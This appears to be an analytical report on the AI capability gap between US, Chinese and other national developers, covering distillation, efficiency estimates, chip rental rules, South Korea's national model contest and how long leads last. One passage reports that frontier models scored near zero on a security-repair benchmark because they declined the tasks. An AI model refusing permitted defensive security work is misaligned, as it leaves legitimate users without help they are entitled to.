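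The amount of useful text is probably much smaller. In a long coding session, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so the same tokens are counted many times. According to MeriTalk, the US agencies described billions of tokens across millions of interactions, which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the total would be 190 billion tokens. That is still more than nine times the size of Olmo 3's set and almost 50 times the 4 billion tokens used to train small models to reason like R1, so the Chinese companies could have discarded most of the text and still had enough.

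But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit. Alibaba made about eight times as many a day as Z.ai, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were among the best Chinese models of the summer. (The comparison is rough, because it covers different periods and leaves out exchanges with other US models.)

Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Qwen 3.6 Plus came out in March and Qwen3.7-Max in May, so most of the exchanges Anthropic counted between May and July came too late for either. Earlier exchanges could have helped, but the headline number is weak evidence about the models already on sale.

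### Carrying Chinese progress or saving some months

Lambert thinks distillation helps most in early fine-tuning, where examples from a stronger model can get a student model started on an unfamiliar kind of task, such as research-level physics. Most of the work comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing at that stage, so a follower still needs that computing even if it uses distillation.

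*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also uses distillation, concludes that cutting off distillation would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. A model without a teacher can attempt each problem many times and train on the attempts that succeed, as R1-Zero did when it learned to reason without worked examples. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as US developers already do. The author suspects that they prefer to copy models because it is much cheaper.

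Anthropic's findings weaken this argument. The Zyphra researcher thinks the real difficulty in reinforcement learning is in work such as building varied tasks and reliable checks. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments, and Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Losing access to Claude could therefore slow reinforcement learning, the stage at which copied answers are least useful. Still, this use of Claude is closer to ordinary engineering help than to distillation, and Chinese models can probably do some of the same work.

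Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company approach a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers did not rely on distillation alone, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. GPT-5 mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

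A saving in computing can be turned into time. Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. If it grows at the frontier by a factor g each year, a saving by a factor s is worth

12 × log s / log g months

If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, and leading developers also use four times as much computing each year, then g is 16 and a three- to fivefold saving is equivalent to about five to seven months of progress. Losing that saving would roughly double a lag of six or seven months.

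That estimate is probably too high, because it applies the saving to the whole of training, and a large model still needs its own initial training and reinforcement learning. A projection in Tom's Hardware puts the lag at nine months if US companies curb distillation, which implies a saving of two or three months. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily measure the effect in months. A reasonable guess is that distillation saves between two and seven months, with the lower half of that range more likely.

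Successfully blocking distillation would be the best test of how much it helps Chinese developers. If distillation saves them a few months, their lag should grow once and then settle. If their progress depends on it, the lag should keep growing by nearly a month every month, because they would have little new to learn from. Some Chinese developers delayed releases in the autumn of 2026, and some observers partly blame stronger American defences, but a few months of delays fit both predictions.

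A controlled experiment would be quicker. A developer could train only one of two copies of a base model on a US model's answers, then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison comes close, but DeepSeek gave its distilled models no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the comparison does not show how much of their advantage would have lasted.

Existing results favour a smaller role for distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro's record score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is hard to explain by copying models that scored lower. Kimi K3's long lag in hard mathematics, where US models answer questions freely, suggests that access to a good teacher model was not enough to catch up. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which suggests that their training data included Claude's text, but not that this text made them much better.

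### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Pure imitation trains a student model only to match its teacher, since the loss is lowest when the two models' probabilities are the same. Developers can train a better student by choosing which of the teacher's outputs it imitates. If a teacher solves a hard problem in 40% of its attempts and a program can check the answer, a developer can sample several solutions and keep only the correct ones. The student then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, and improve further through reinforcement learning.

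Lambert believes that a Claude Sonnet model overtook the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open training sets have struggled to use the newest models as teachers. A follower may therefore lose less than expected if leaders block access to only their best models.

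Timing is harder to overcome. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. But a follower must then train its own model, which Epoch AI assumes might take three months, and the leaders keep working in the meantime. If a follower can get a new ability only by distilling a leader's model, it will get that ability months after the leader, and later still if the leader uses the model privately before releasing it.

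Epoch AI concludes that a company can pass the frontier only through its own innovations, although copying can bring it close enough for a good idea to put it ahead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation will be a temporary setback that hurts independent developers most and large technology firms least. Moonshot and Z.ai, which built the strongest Chinese models of the summer of 2026, are both independent, so the companies that have come closest to the frontier may not be the best placed to withstand the loss of distillation.

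## How cheaper training and scarce chips change the lag

Even without a US model to copy, a follower can match an old result by waiting, because the computing needed to train a model with an already achieved capability falls every year. The factor by which it falls each year is called catch-up efficiency. If the factor is 10, a training run that needs 100,000 chips this year will need 10,000 next year. The factor covers only savings from better algorithms and training data, and better chips reduce the cost further.

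### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The lowest common estimate is that the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, so the estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning behind models such as o1 and R1.

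*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, gives about 6. It relates a model's capability C to F, the number of operations used to train it:

C = s × ln F + b

The slope s is the gain from more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of s comes from only three groups of models, all in Meta's Llama series. Models in each group differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of computing. The average slope across the groups is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on the slope. Llama 2 alone gives 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

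Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score level on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher recorded the least computing anyone had used to reach it by each date. Across score levels, this amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of almost 60. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. Scher's best guess was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

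One pair of Alibaba models makes the fast estimates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training computing. At that rate, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability would fall roughly 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes far more text before it answers, and Scher found that it cost more to run. Some of the computing saved in training had moved to everyday use, which also needs chips.

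A commenter on Scher's post objected that the estimate is inflated because newer models are more likely to be trained towards the benchmarks, but still forecast a factor of about 13 for the following year. Both forecasts used the index's old scale, which Artificial Analysis replaced in January 2026, so they are now hard to check.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and settles on about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The disagreement had not narrowed by August 2026, when *The Closing Window* gave a range of 3 to 60. Scher's approach is more relevant to a follower because it includes gains from learning from existing models, whereas *A Rosetta Stone* tries to exclude distilled models.

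### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose a follower has 1/k of the computing that the leader used for some result, and the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is 1/gᵗ of the original, so the follower can match the result when gᵗ = k. The wait is therefore

t = ln k / ln g years

If the follower's own computing power grows by a factor of c each year, the wait shortens to ln k / (ln g + ln c). The last column of the table assumes c = 5, the annual growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the largest training runs.

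| Yearly efficiency factor | Wait with a third of the leader's computing | Wait with a tenth | Wait with a tenth, growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 5 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60 | 3 months | 7 months | 5 months |

If a follower is limited to a tenth of the computing the leader originally used, only the highest estimate of efficiency gains gives a wait as short as China's average lag of seven months on the ECI. For Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months, efficiency would have to improve more than 500-fold a year. So either the simple formula leaves out something that helps Chinese developers, or they have more than a tenth of the computing. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the leading US companies don't publish how much computing they use.

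Growth in training compute probably explains much of the difference, as the last column shows, but not every Chinese developer has needed it to improve. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2-Exp, released nine months later, used 3.8 × 10²⁴, yet it scored 12 points higher on the ECI. These figures cover mainly pre-training, so most of the gain probably came from teaching the model to reason.

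Distillation also shortens the wait, though Scher's estimates already include some of its effect. Knowing that a result is possible shortens it too, because the follower can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. The formula counts only the final training run.

The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at a given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same capability. If a Chinese developer needs half as much computing as a US one, a tenfold shortage of chips works like a fivefold shortage. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 6 a year, the wait then drops from 15 months to 11.

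Followers with few chips may also gain less than the leader from the same published method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports experiments suggesting that some improvements save more computing in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the advantage of a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) over an older type of network rose from 6 times to 26 times when the computing used rose 30-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which progress eventually stops if computing stops growing. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were tiny compared with commercial training runs, so it is unclear how much the effect matters to a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips.

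### Why the leader gains too

A follower that matches an old result may still trail the leader's newest model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the computing power it already has. A company with more chips can therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

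In the equation from *A Rosetta Stone*, b is the same for two developers that use equally good methods, so it cancels out and leaves a capability gap of s × ln k. This gap depends on the difference in computing. Faster improvement in efficiency shortens the lag in months, because the frontier passes each level sooner, but it doesn't change the gap in capability.

A developer with a tenth of the computing would have a gap of 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. The frontier gained about 0.55 units a year, so that gap equals a lag of eight and a half months, or six to ten months using the slopes from the separate Llama groups. This is close to the measured lag, so a shortage of that size could explain the lag without any difference in skill, though it does not prove that Chinese developers have a tenth of the computing.

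By the same calculation, the lag grows by about two and a half months each time a follower's computing power halves relative to the leader's. The lag therefore changes much less than the number of chips does, at least while methods continue to spread.

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to do better than this if they increase their spending faster than followers or keep new methods secret. Followers can close the gap if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer gains little by spending more on that task. The situation is now similar for high-school mathematics.

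### Delays in the autumn of 2026

Chinese developers had partly avoided the shortage of advanced chips at home by renting computing abroad. On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began to require licences for large rentals of this kind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from 26 November, puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), companies already renting out such computing have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and US officials will decide case by case.

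A cluster of 750 chips, small for a leading developer, would take about five months to repeat V3's training, which used 2.8 million chip-hours. The same cluster would take about 14 months to train a model on as much text if the model used 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but was already behind schedule. One anonymous source told Reuters that US defences against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware attributes the existing delay to a lack of chips, but Reuters' source mentioned chips only as a reason for further delay.

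Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart. A person familiar with the company's operations said it expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Kimi K4 could then arrive around the middle of 2027. This is a worst case, since the US government may grant some licences. Moonshot has also been looking for computing in Europe, but the rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States.

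Longer intervals between releases raise a company's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag grows until the next release. If the frontier advances steadily, a company whose models come out 4.4 months behind, as K3 did, lags by an average of 7.4 months if it releases a model every six months and 10.4 months if it releases one a year. China's overall lag should grow less than a single company's, because other companies release models in between and developers can improve old ones.

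DeepSeek is a partial precedent. In August 2025 it delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek kept updating V3 instead. China's lag on the ECI grew from 3.3 months in July to 7.5 in December, though one company's chip problem is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Forecasters mostly expected the lag to grow again. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap would widen in the near term, but didn't say by how much. Tom's Hardware gave a figure of up to nine months without naming a forecaster or method. That figure is not extreme, because by the two-and-a-half-month rule, a seven-month lag would grow to nine months if Chinese developers lost about 40% of their computing power relative to US developers.

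### Chips, distillation defences or faster US progress

The autumn's events are only a partial natural experiment, because three things changed at almost the same time. Chinese developers faced tighter limits on chips and better defences against distillation, while US companies released much stronger models. The first two changes also interact, because a developer that can no longer collect Claude's answers has to spend more computing on making its own training examples, just as computing becomes scarcer.

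The new chip rule cannot be the main cause of the gap seen in November, because existing rentals could continue until February and a large model takes months to train. The rule may have had some effect early, since The Information reported in November that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. But apart from the change of method, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened mostly because of new US models, so faster US progress is the best-supported explanation so far.

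The evidence on distillation is mixed. Chan expects defences against it to slow updates to existing models first, because developers use copied answers mostly in post-training, with chip limits slowing new flagship models later. Yet K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, both updates to existing models, came out in the autumn, while the new flagship GLM-5.5 was late. The updates may have relied on data collected before the defences improved. Reuters reports that the defences have slowed Moonshot, which has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

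Differences between companies may eventually help separate the causes. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems that use Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two after February, the chip rule will be the most likely reason, provided Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. If all four keep improving at their old pace but the gap still grows, the cause will be faster progress in the United States.

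## Developers in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and India

Developers in Europe, South Korea and Japan can buy the Nvidia chips that US rules keep from China, and they could read DeepSeek's papers as soon as Chinese developers could. If publishing the methods were enough to erase a lead, these developers should be at least as close to the frontier as the Chinese ones. In 2026 a French company and a Korean startup probably came within months of the frontier, but the best Indian model was nearly two years behind.

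### Scores on the Artificial Analysis index

The table uses two versions of the Artificial Analysis index. The Indian, Korean and Emirati scores are on version 4.1.1, from August, when Claude Opus 5 led with 63.1 and Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model with 59.7. The Indian score comes from Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), the Korean score from Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘독파모’ 후발주자 모티프의 이변*, and the Emirati score from Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*. The French score, from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, is on version 4.3.2, from October, when the leading model had 58.

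| Country | Model | Score (version) | When a US model first reached it | When a Chinese model first reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 (preview), October 2026 | 38 (4.3.2) | February to June 2026 | April to July 2026 |
| South Korea | Motif 3, August 2026 | 47 (4.1.1) | June 2026 or earlier | July 2026 or earlier |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-V2 | 14 (4.1.1) | September 2024 to August 2025 | 2025 |
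| India | Sarvam 105B, 2026 | 11.9 (4.1.1, an estimate) | September 2024 | probably January 2025 |
| Japan | none ranked above India's | – | – | – |

Only the US date for India comes from a direct comparison. Business Today found that OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first model to score above 11.9. The other dates are estimates based on how older models rank against each other.

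The most useful comparison for Mistral is DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model when it came out in April. According to yaroslavvb, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February, was the first closed model to equal V4 Pro. An August update of V4 Pro scored 36 on version 4.3.2, just below Mistral Large 4, while Kimi K3, from July, scored 44. Claude Fable 5, from June, had outscored K3 on an earlier version. If the models rank in about the same order on both versions, Mistral was roughly three to five months behind China and four to eight months behind the United States.

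Those lags may be underestimates, as lags on this index often are. On the harder version 5 of the index, the same preview scored only 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The website Globaia points out that Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models, so version 5 can't show when an earlier model first reached the preview's score.

Motif 3 scored 47 and Mistral Large 4 scored 38, but on different versions, so the scores can't be compared directly. Kimi K3 has a score on both versions, and Mistral Large 4 is 6 points below it while Motif 3 is 13 points below. That fits Artificial Analysis's October ranking, which had Mistral Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China.

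Deciding which country a model belongs to can also be hard. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* assigns Gemini 3 Pro, which set the record on the ECI in November 2025, to the United Kingdom, presumably because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. By that count, Europe had the most capable model that month. But an American company owns Google DeepMind and controls access to its models, so for questions about rivalry between states it makes more sense to count Gemini as American.

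### Mistral's small cluster and its choice of markets

Mistral released the preview of Large 4 on 6 October. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses around 50 billion of them for each token. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes the cluster that trained it as extremely small, and IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts the cluster at 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. That is small for a frontier developer in 2026, but the cluster's maximum computing speed is about four times that of the one DeepSeek used for V3.

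A shortage of chips probably does not fully explain Mistral's lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has a third as many parameters as Large 4 and uses 18 billion per token, so training it should take roughly a third as much computing per token. It still scored four points higher. Mistral said Large 4 was still in training when the preview was released, but the later version scored only a point higher than the preview.

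Large 4 does much better in some specialised fields. It scored 81.7% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, which tests whether a model can reproduce and repair security flaws. Mistral says this is the highest score of any model, but the lead is due in large part to other models' refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they declined tasks. On another hacking test, DeepsecBench-AA, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%.

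That willingness is part of Mistral's business plan. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers have very limited or no access to closed models for defending their networks. In the company's early results, Large 4 also did better than Kimi K3 in legal work but worse in coding. Artificial Analysis measured Large 4 at 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67%.

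### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT started a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The model was supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

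On the August version of the index, the target of 95% of the leader's score was 59.9. Motif 3 scored 47, or 74% of the leader's score, and even Kimi K3 just missed the target. Whether a model meets such a target also depends on the index's scale. The October revision lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro from about 95% of the leader's score to 79%.

#### What counts as training from scratch

The contest required teams to train their models from scratch. Strictly, this means starting with random parameters and setting all of them through the team's own training. A developer can do that and still copy a published design or use text generated by a foreign model.

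In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud, an arm of Korea's largest search company, for breaking this rule. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry found Naver had fine-tuned existing overseas models. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* describes the offence more narrowly, as direct use of part of an Alibaba model. Using part of a model differs from fine-tuning one, because a developer can borrow one component, such as the part that processes images, and still train its own language model.

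KBS World adds that Naver had passed the technical evaluation, so the ministry removed a strong competitor only for lack of independence. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), Naver, NC AI (the other team eliminated in January) and Kakao (a large internet company that had missed the original shortlist) all declined to apply for a second chance. The startup Motif Technologies took the vacant place.

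#### The elimination of Motif

In August the ministry also eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest index score of the four teams then remaining. Upstage's Solar Open2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31.

The index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. A Korean agency's benchmarks counted for another 15, experts' scores for 35 and users' scores for 25. If the ministry multiplied each index score by a quarter, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports a four-point gap between the best and worst teams on all benchmarks combined. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said Motif did less well on usability and applicability.

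*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores. Motif's complaint has some merit if the aim is to approach the frontier. However, the index doesn't test Korean, and all the teams had a reason to train for a test that counted towards the result. Segye Ilbo (2026) describes a wider Korean debate about training for tests, but gives no evidence that Motif did this more than the other teams.

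Motif's result also shows that size wasn't the main obstacle, since Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters and K-EXAONE 2.0 has about 750 billion. According to Segye Ilbo, LG spent much of its limited time making the model larger and seems to have had too little left for post-training. LG had worked within similar limits on the first K-EXAONE. A company researcher said in The Korea Herald's *LG's K-Exaone breaks into global top 10 AI rankings* that LG used about half of its data and planned around the time and infrastructure it had.

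#### Chips and a separate frontier programme

After the August evaluation, the government raised its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. A B200 can do more than twice as many 16-bit calculations per second as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. Even if the three teams split 1,000 chips equally, each could repeat V3's training in about five months. Korean teams have enough computing power to train a model like V3, but doing so would leave them little for experiments, and the best Chinese models are now far ahead of V3.

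Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that South Korea's government now plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won. The original contest is due to choose two finalists in February, but nobody has settled how the two programmes will divide the work. The second programme suggests that officials no longer expect the contest alone to reach the frontier.

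South Korea made fast progress in 2026. The first K-EXAONE, which won January's evaluation, scores 22 on the version where Motif 3 scores 47. The best score in the contest more than doubled in about seven months.

### The Emirates, India and Japan

In 2023 the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time. The institute had turned to smaller models by 2025, when its Falcon-H1 series had at most 34 billion parameters. K2-V2, the Emirati model in the table, comes from another Abu Dhabi developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, which also makes the reasoning model K2 Think.

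K2 Think V2's developers aim for openness, which capability scores don't measure. They disclose the model's training data and methods as well as its weights, so it shares first place on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Leaderboard* with Switzerland's Apertus and the American Olmo models. Such disclosure makes a model useful to researchers who want to know how it learned something, even if it is far behind the frontier.

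India's Sarvam specialises in Indian languages and low prices. Business Today calculates that work costing $10 with Claude Opus 5 costs about seven cents with Sarvam 105B. On the index's tests of general ability, 171 of the 257 models on sale in August scored higher than Sarvam's, and OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120b scored twice as high. None of the nine tests uses an Indian language, so they don't show whether Sarvam's model is better than its rivals at, say, reading a land record in Marathi.

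The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024, subsidises computing for Indian developers and chose Sarvam to build a national model. But between January and August 2026, Indian developers released only two models that Artificial Analysis tracks, while US developers released 113 and Chinese developers released 91.

Business Today ranks India ninth of 11 countries by their best model. Japan is not among the eight above it, so Japan's best model either scored below India's 11.9 or wasn't in the ranking. Preferred Networks trains its PLaMo models from scratch with an emphasis on Japanese, which the index doesn't test. Sakana AI, founded in Tokyo in 2023 by former Google researchers, became known for combining existing open models into new ones. This takes far less computing than training a large model, but it depends on others publishing strong models first.

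### Training, adapting and buying

A country can get more capable AI by training its own models, adapting someone else's open-weight models or buying access to a foreign service, and how far it lags behind the leading developers depends greatly on which of these it does.

Training from scratch gives a country the most control, but it is slow and expensive. Sarvam 105B was at least 16 months behind the frontier at release.

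Adapting open weights is faster, because the developer starts with everything the original model can do. The best open models are about six or seven months behind the frontier on the ECI, so a developer that spends three months adapting one should end up nine or ten months behind, even with little computing power of its own. The first K2 Think, from 2025, was made this way from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but K2 Think V2 builds on the institute's own K2-V2.

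The disadvantage is that others decide which weights become available, and some Chinese developers have become more restrictive. A country that relies on adapting Chinese models could fall further behind because of a business decision in Hangzhou or Beijing, though it would keep any weights it had already downloaded.

Buying access to foreign models removes most of the lag for ordinary users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, American models handled 51% of the text from Indian users over seven months of 2026 and Chinese models 43%. These users can use a frontier model on the day of its public release, but the supplier can raise the price, refuse certain tasks or cut them off. Mistral markets its open weights partly as protection against these risks.

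One company can combine these approaches. Artificial Analysis lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among the models available from Mistral, so a European customer who wants a European supplier can apparently buy a Chinese model from Mistral.

Counting only the models trained in a country misses most of the AI that people there use. But the ability to train models matters more for relative gains, because a rival can't take it away as easily as it can an account with a foreign company.

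### Why public methods were not enough

DeepSeek published V3's methods in December 2024. On yaroslavvb's scale, V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus, which came out six months before o1-preview, so V3 probably scores no higher than 11.9. Sarvam 105B, from 2026, is therefore at about V3's level or slightly above it. In April 2026, the ten open-weight models that Artificial Analysis scored highest all came from China. In late November, its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed twelve large open models by Progress Index score, all of them Chinese.

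China's advantage over these countries may come partly from having more developers. A country's lag depends on its best model, so many attempts help even if most fail. For example, if each developer had a 10% chance of producing a near-frontier model in a given half-year, a country with ten developers would have a 65% chance of getting at least one. Korea's contest reduces the number of attempts to give the finalists more chips. That makes sense only if a lack of chips limits Korea more than a lack of attempts, and Motif's result is some evidence that it doesn't.

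Distillation may explain part of the difference. If it saves Chinese developers two to seven months, and Mistral does without it, that could account for Mistral's whole lag behind China, but not for India's lag of well over a year. Money and experienced researchers probably matter more in India, though their effects are hard to separate from the effect of having few developers.

This evidence limits the claim that leads vanish by themselves. Published methods made catching up possible, but mainly for developers that could train large models repeatedly and put a lot of work into post-training. The evidence doesn't show that only Chinese developers can do this, since Motif 3 scored two points higher than MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and Mistral passed the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

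The objection that most of these developers never tried to reach the frontier is fair for K2 Think V2 and partly fair for Sarvam. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, argued in August that India should stop chasing the frontier and concentrate on applications, because larger models and data centres eventually become commodities. The objection doesn't apply to Korea, which set a target of 95%, or to Mistral, which presents Large 4 as a frontier open-weight model.

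A developer's choice not to compete is also hard to separate from its lack of means. LG planned its first model around the chips and time it was given, and a company that can't afford a frontier model has good reason to specialise. Chinese developers also offered low prices and open weights, but they kept training larger and better models. If India follows Nilekani's advice, it may build a large software industry, but Indian companies will still depend on American or Chinese developers for their strongest models.

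## How long leads last for models, companies and countries

A model typically holds the top score on the ECI for about seven weeks before another passes it, and a company for about eleven. The United States has led without a break since the record began in January 2023. The common claim that AI leads are short is therefore true of models and partly true of companies, but so far not of the leading country.

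### Models

Epoch AI measures a model's lead from its release until a higher-scoring model is released. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the top place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led longest, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.

This count slightly understates how long leads lasted, because any gain in score, however small, ends a lead. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 after 61 days by scoring half a point higher, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If that change were ignored, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, longer than o1 did.

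Later editions of the index can also change who led. In the edition used for these tenures, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but by September Epoch AI's scores put Fable 5 ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first in October. After a change of statistical method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model.

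### Companies

The next table groups the leading models by company. The last three rows rely on later editions of the index, and their dates are less exact.

| Company | Start of lead | Model that took the lead | Time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 days |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 days |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 days |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 days |
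| OpenAI | September 2024 | o1-mini | 194 days |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3 | 216 days |
| Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | about 6 months |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 3 months |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 2 months |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | unfinished |

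Only about eight of the 17 changes of top model up to June 2026 moved the lead to another company. In most of the others, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the time between March 2023 and November 2026, and none of its rivals' completed leads lasted much longer than 12 weeks. Companies therefore keep the lead longer than individual models do, at least in OpenAI's case. But one of OpenAI's long leads was nearly split in two on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 0.3 points lower.

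A company that is far behind can close most of the gap with one release. By April 2026, Meta's best model on the index was still Llama 4 Maverick, which scored lower than OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024, so Meta was almost 19 months behind. Its new model, Muse Spark, then matched a level OpenAI had reached in December 2025, which cut the lag to four months.

The US lead over China is the lead of whichever of three American companies is ahead at the time, and other American companies can be behind Chinese ones. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scored 148.9, a level OpenAI had passed eight months earlier with GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released three days after Grok, scored 151.4, which put it five months behind the leader.

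### The country

All the leading models in the table are American. Chinese models have led on narrower tests, such as Arena's votes on web pages, but never on the ECI.

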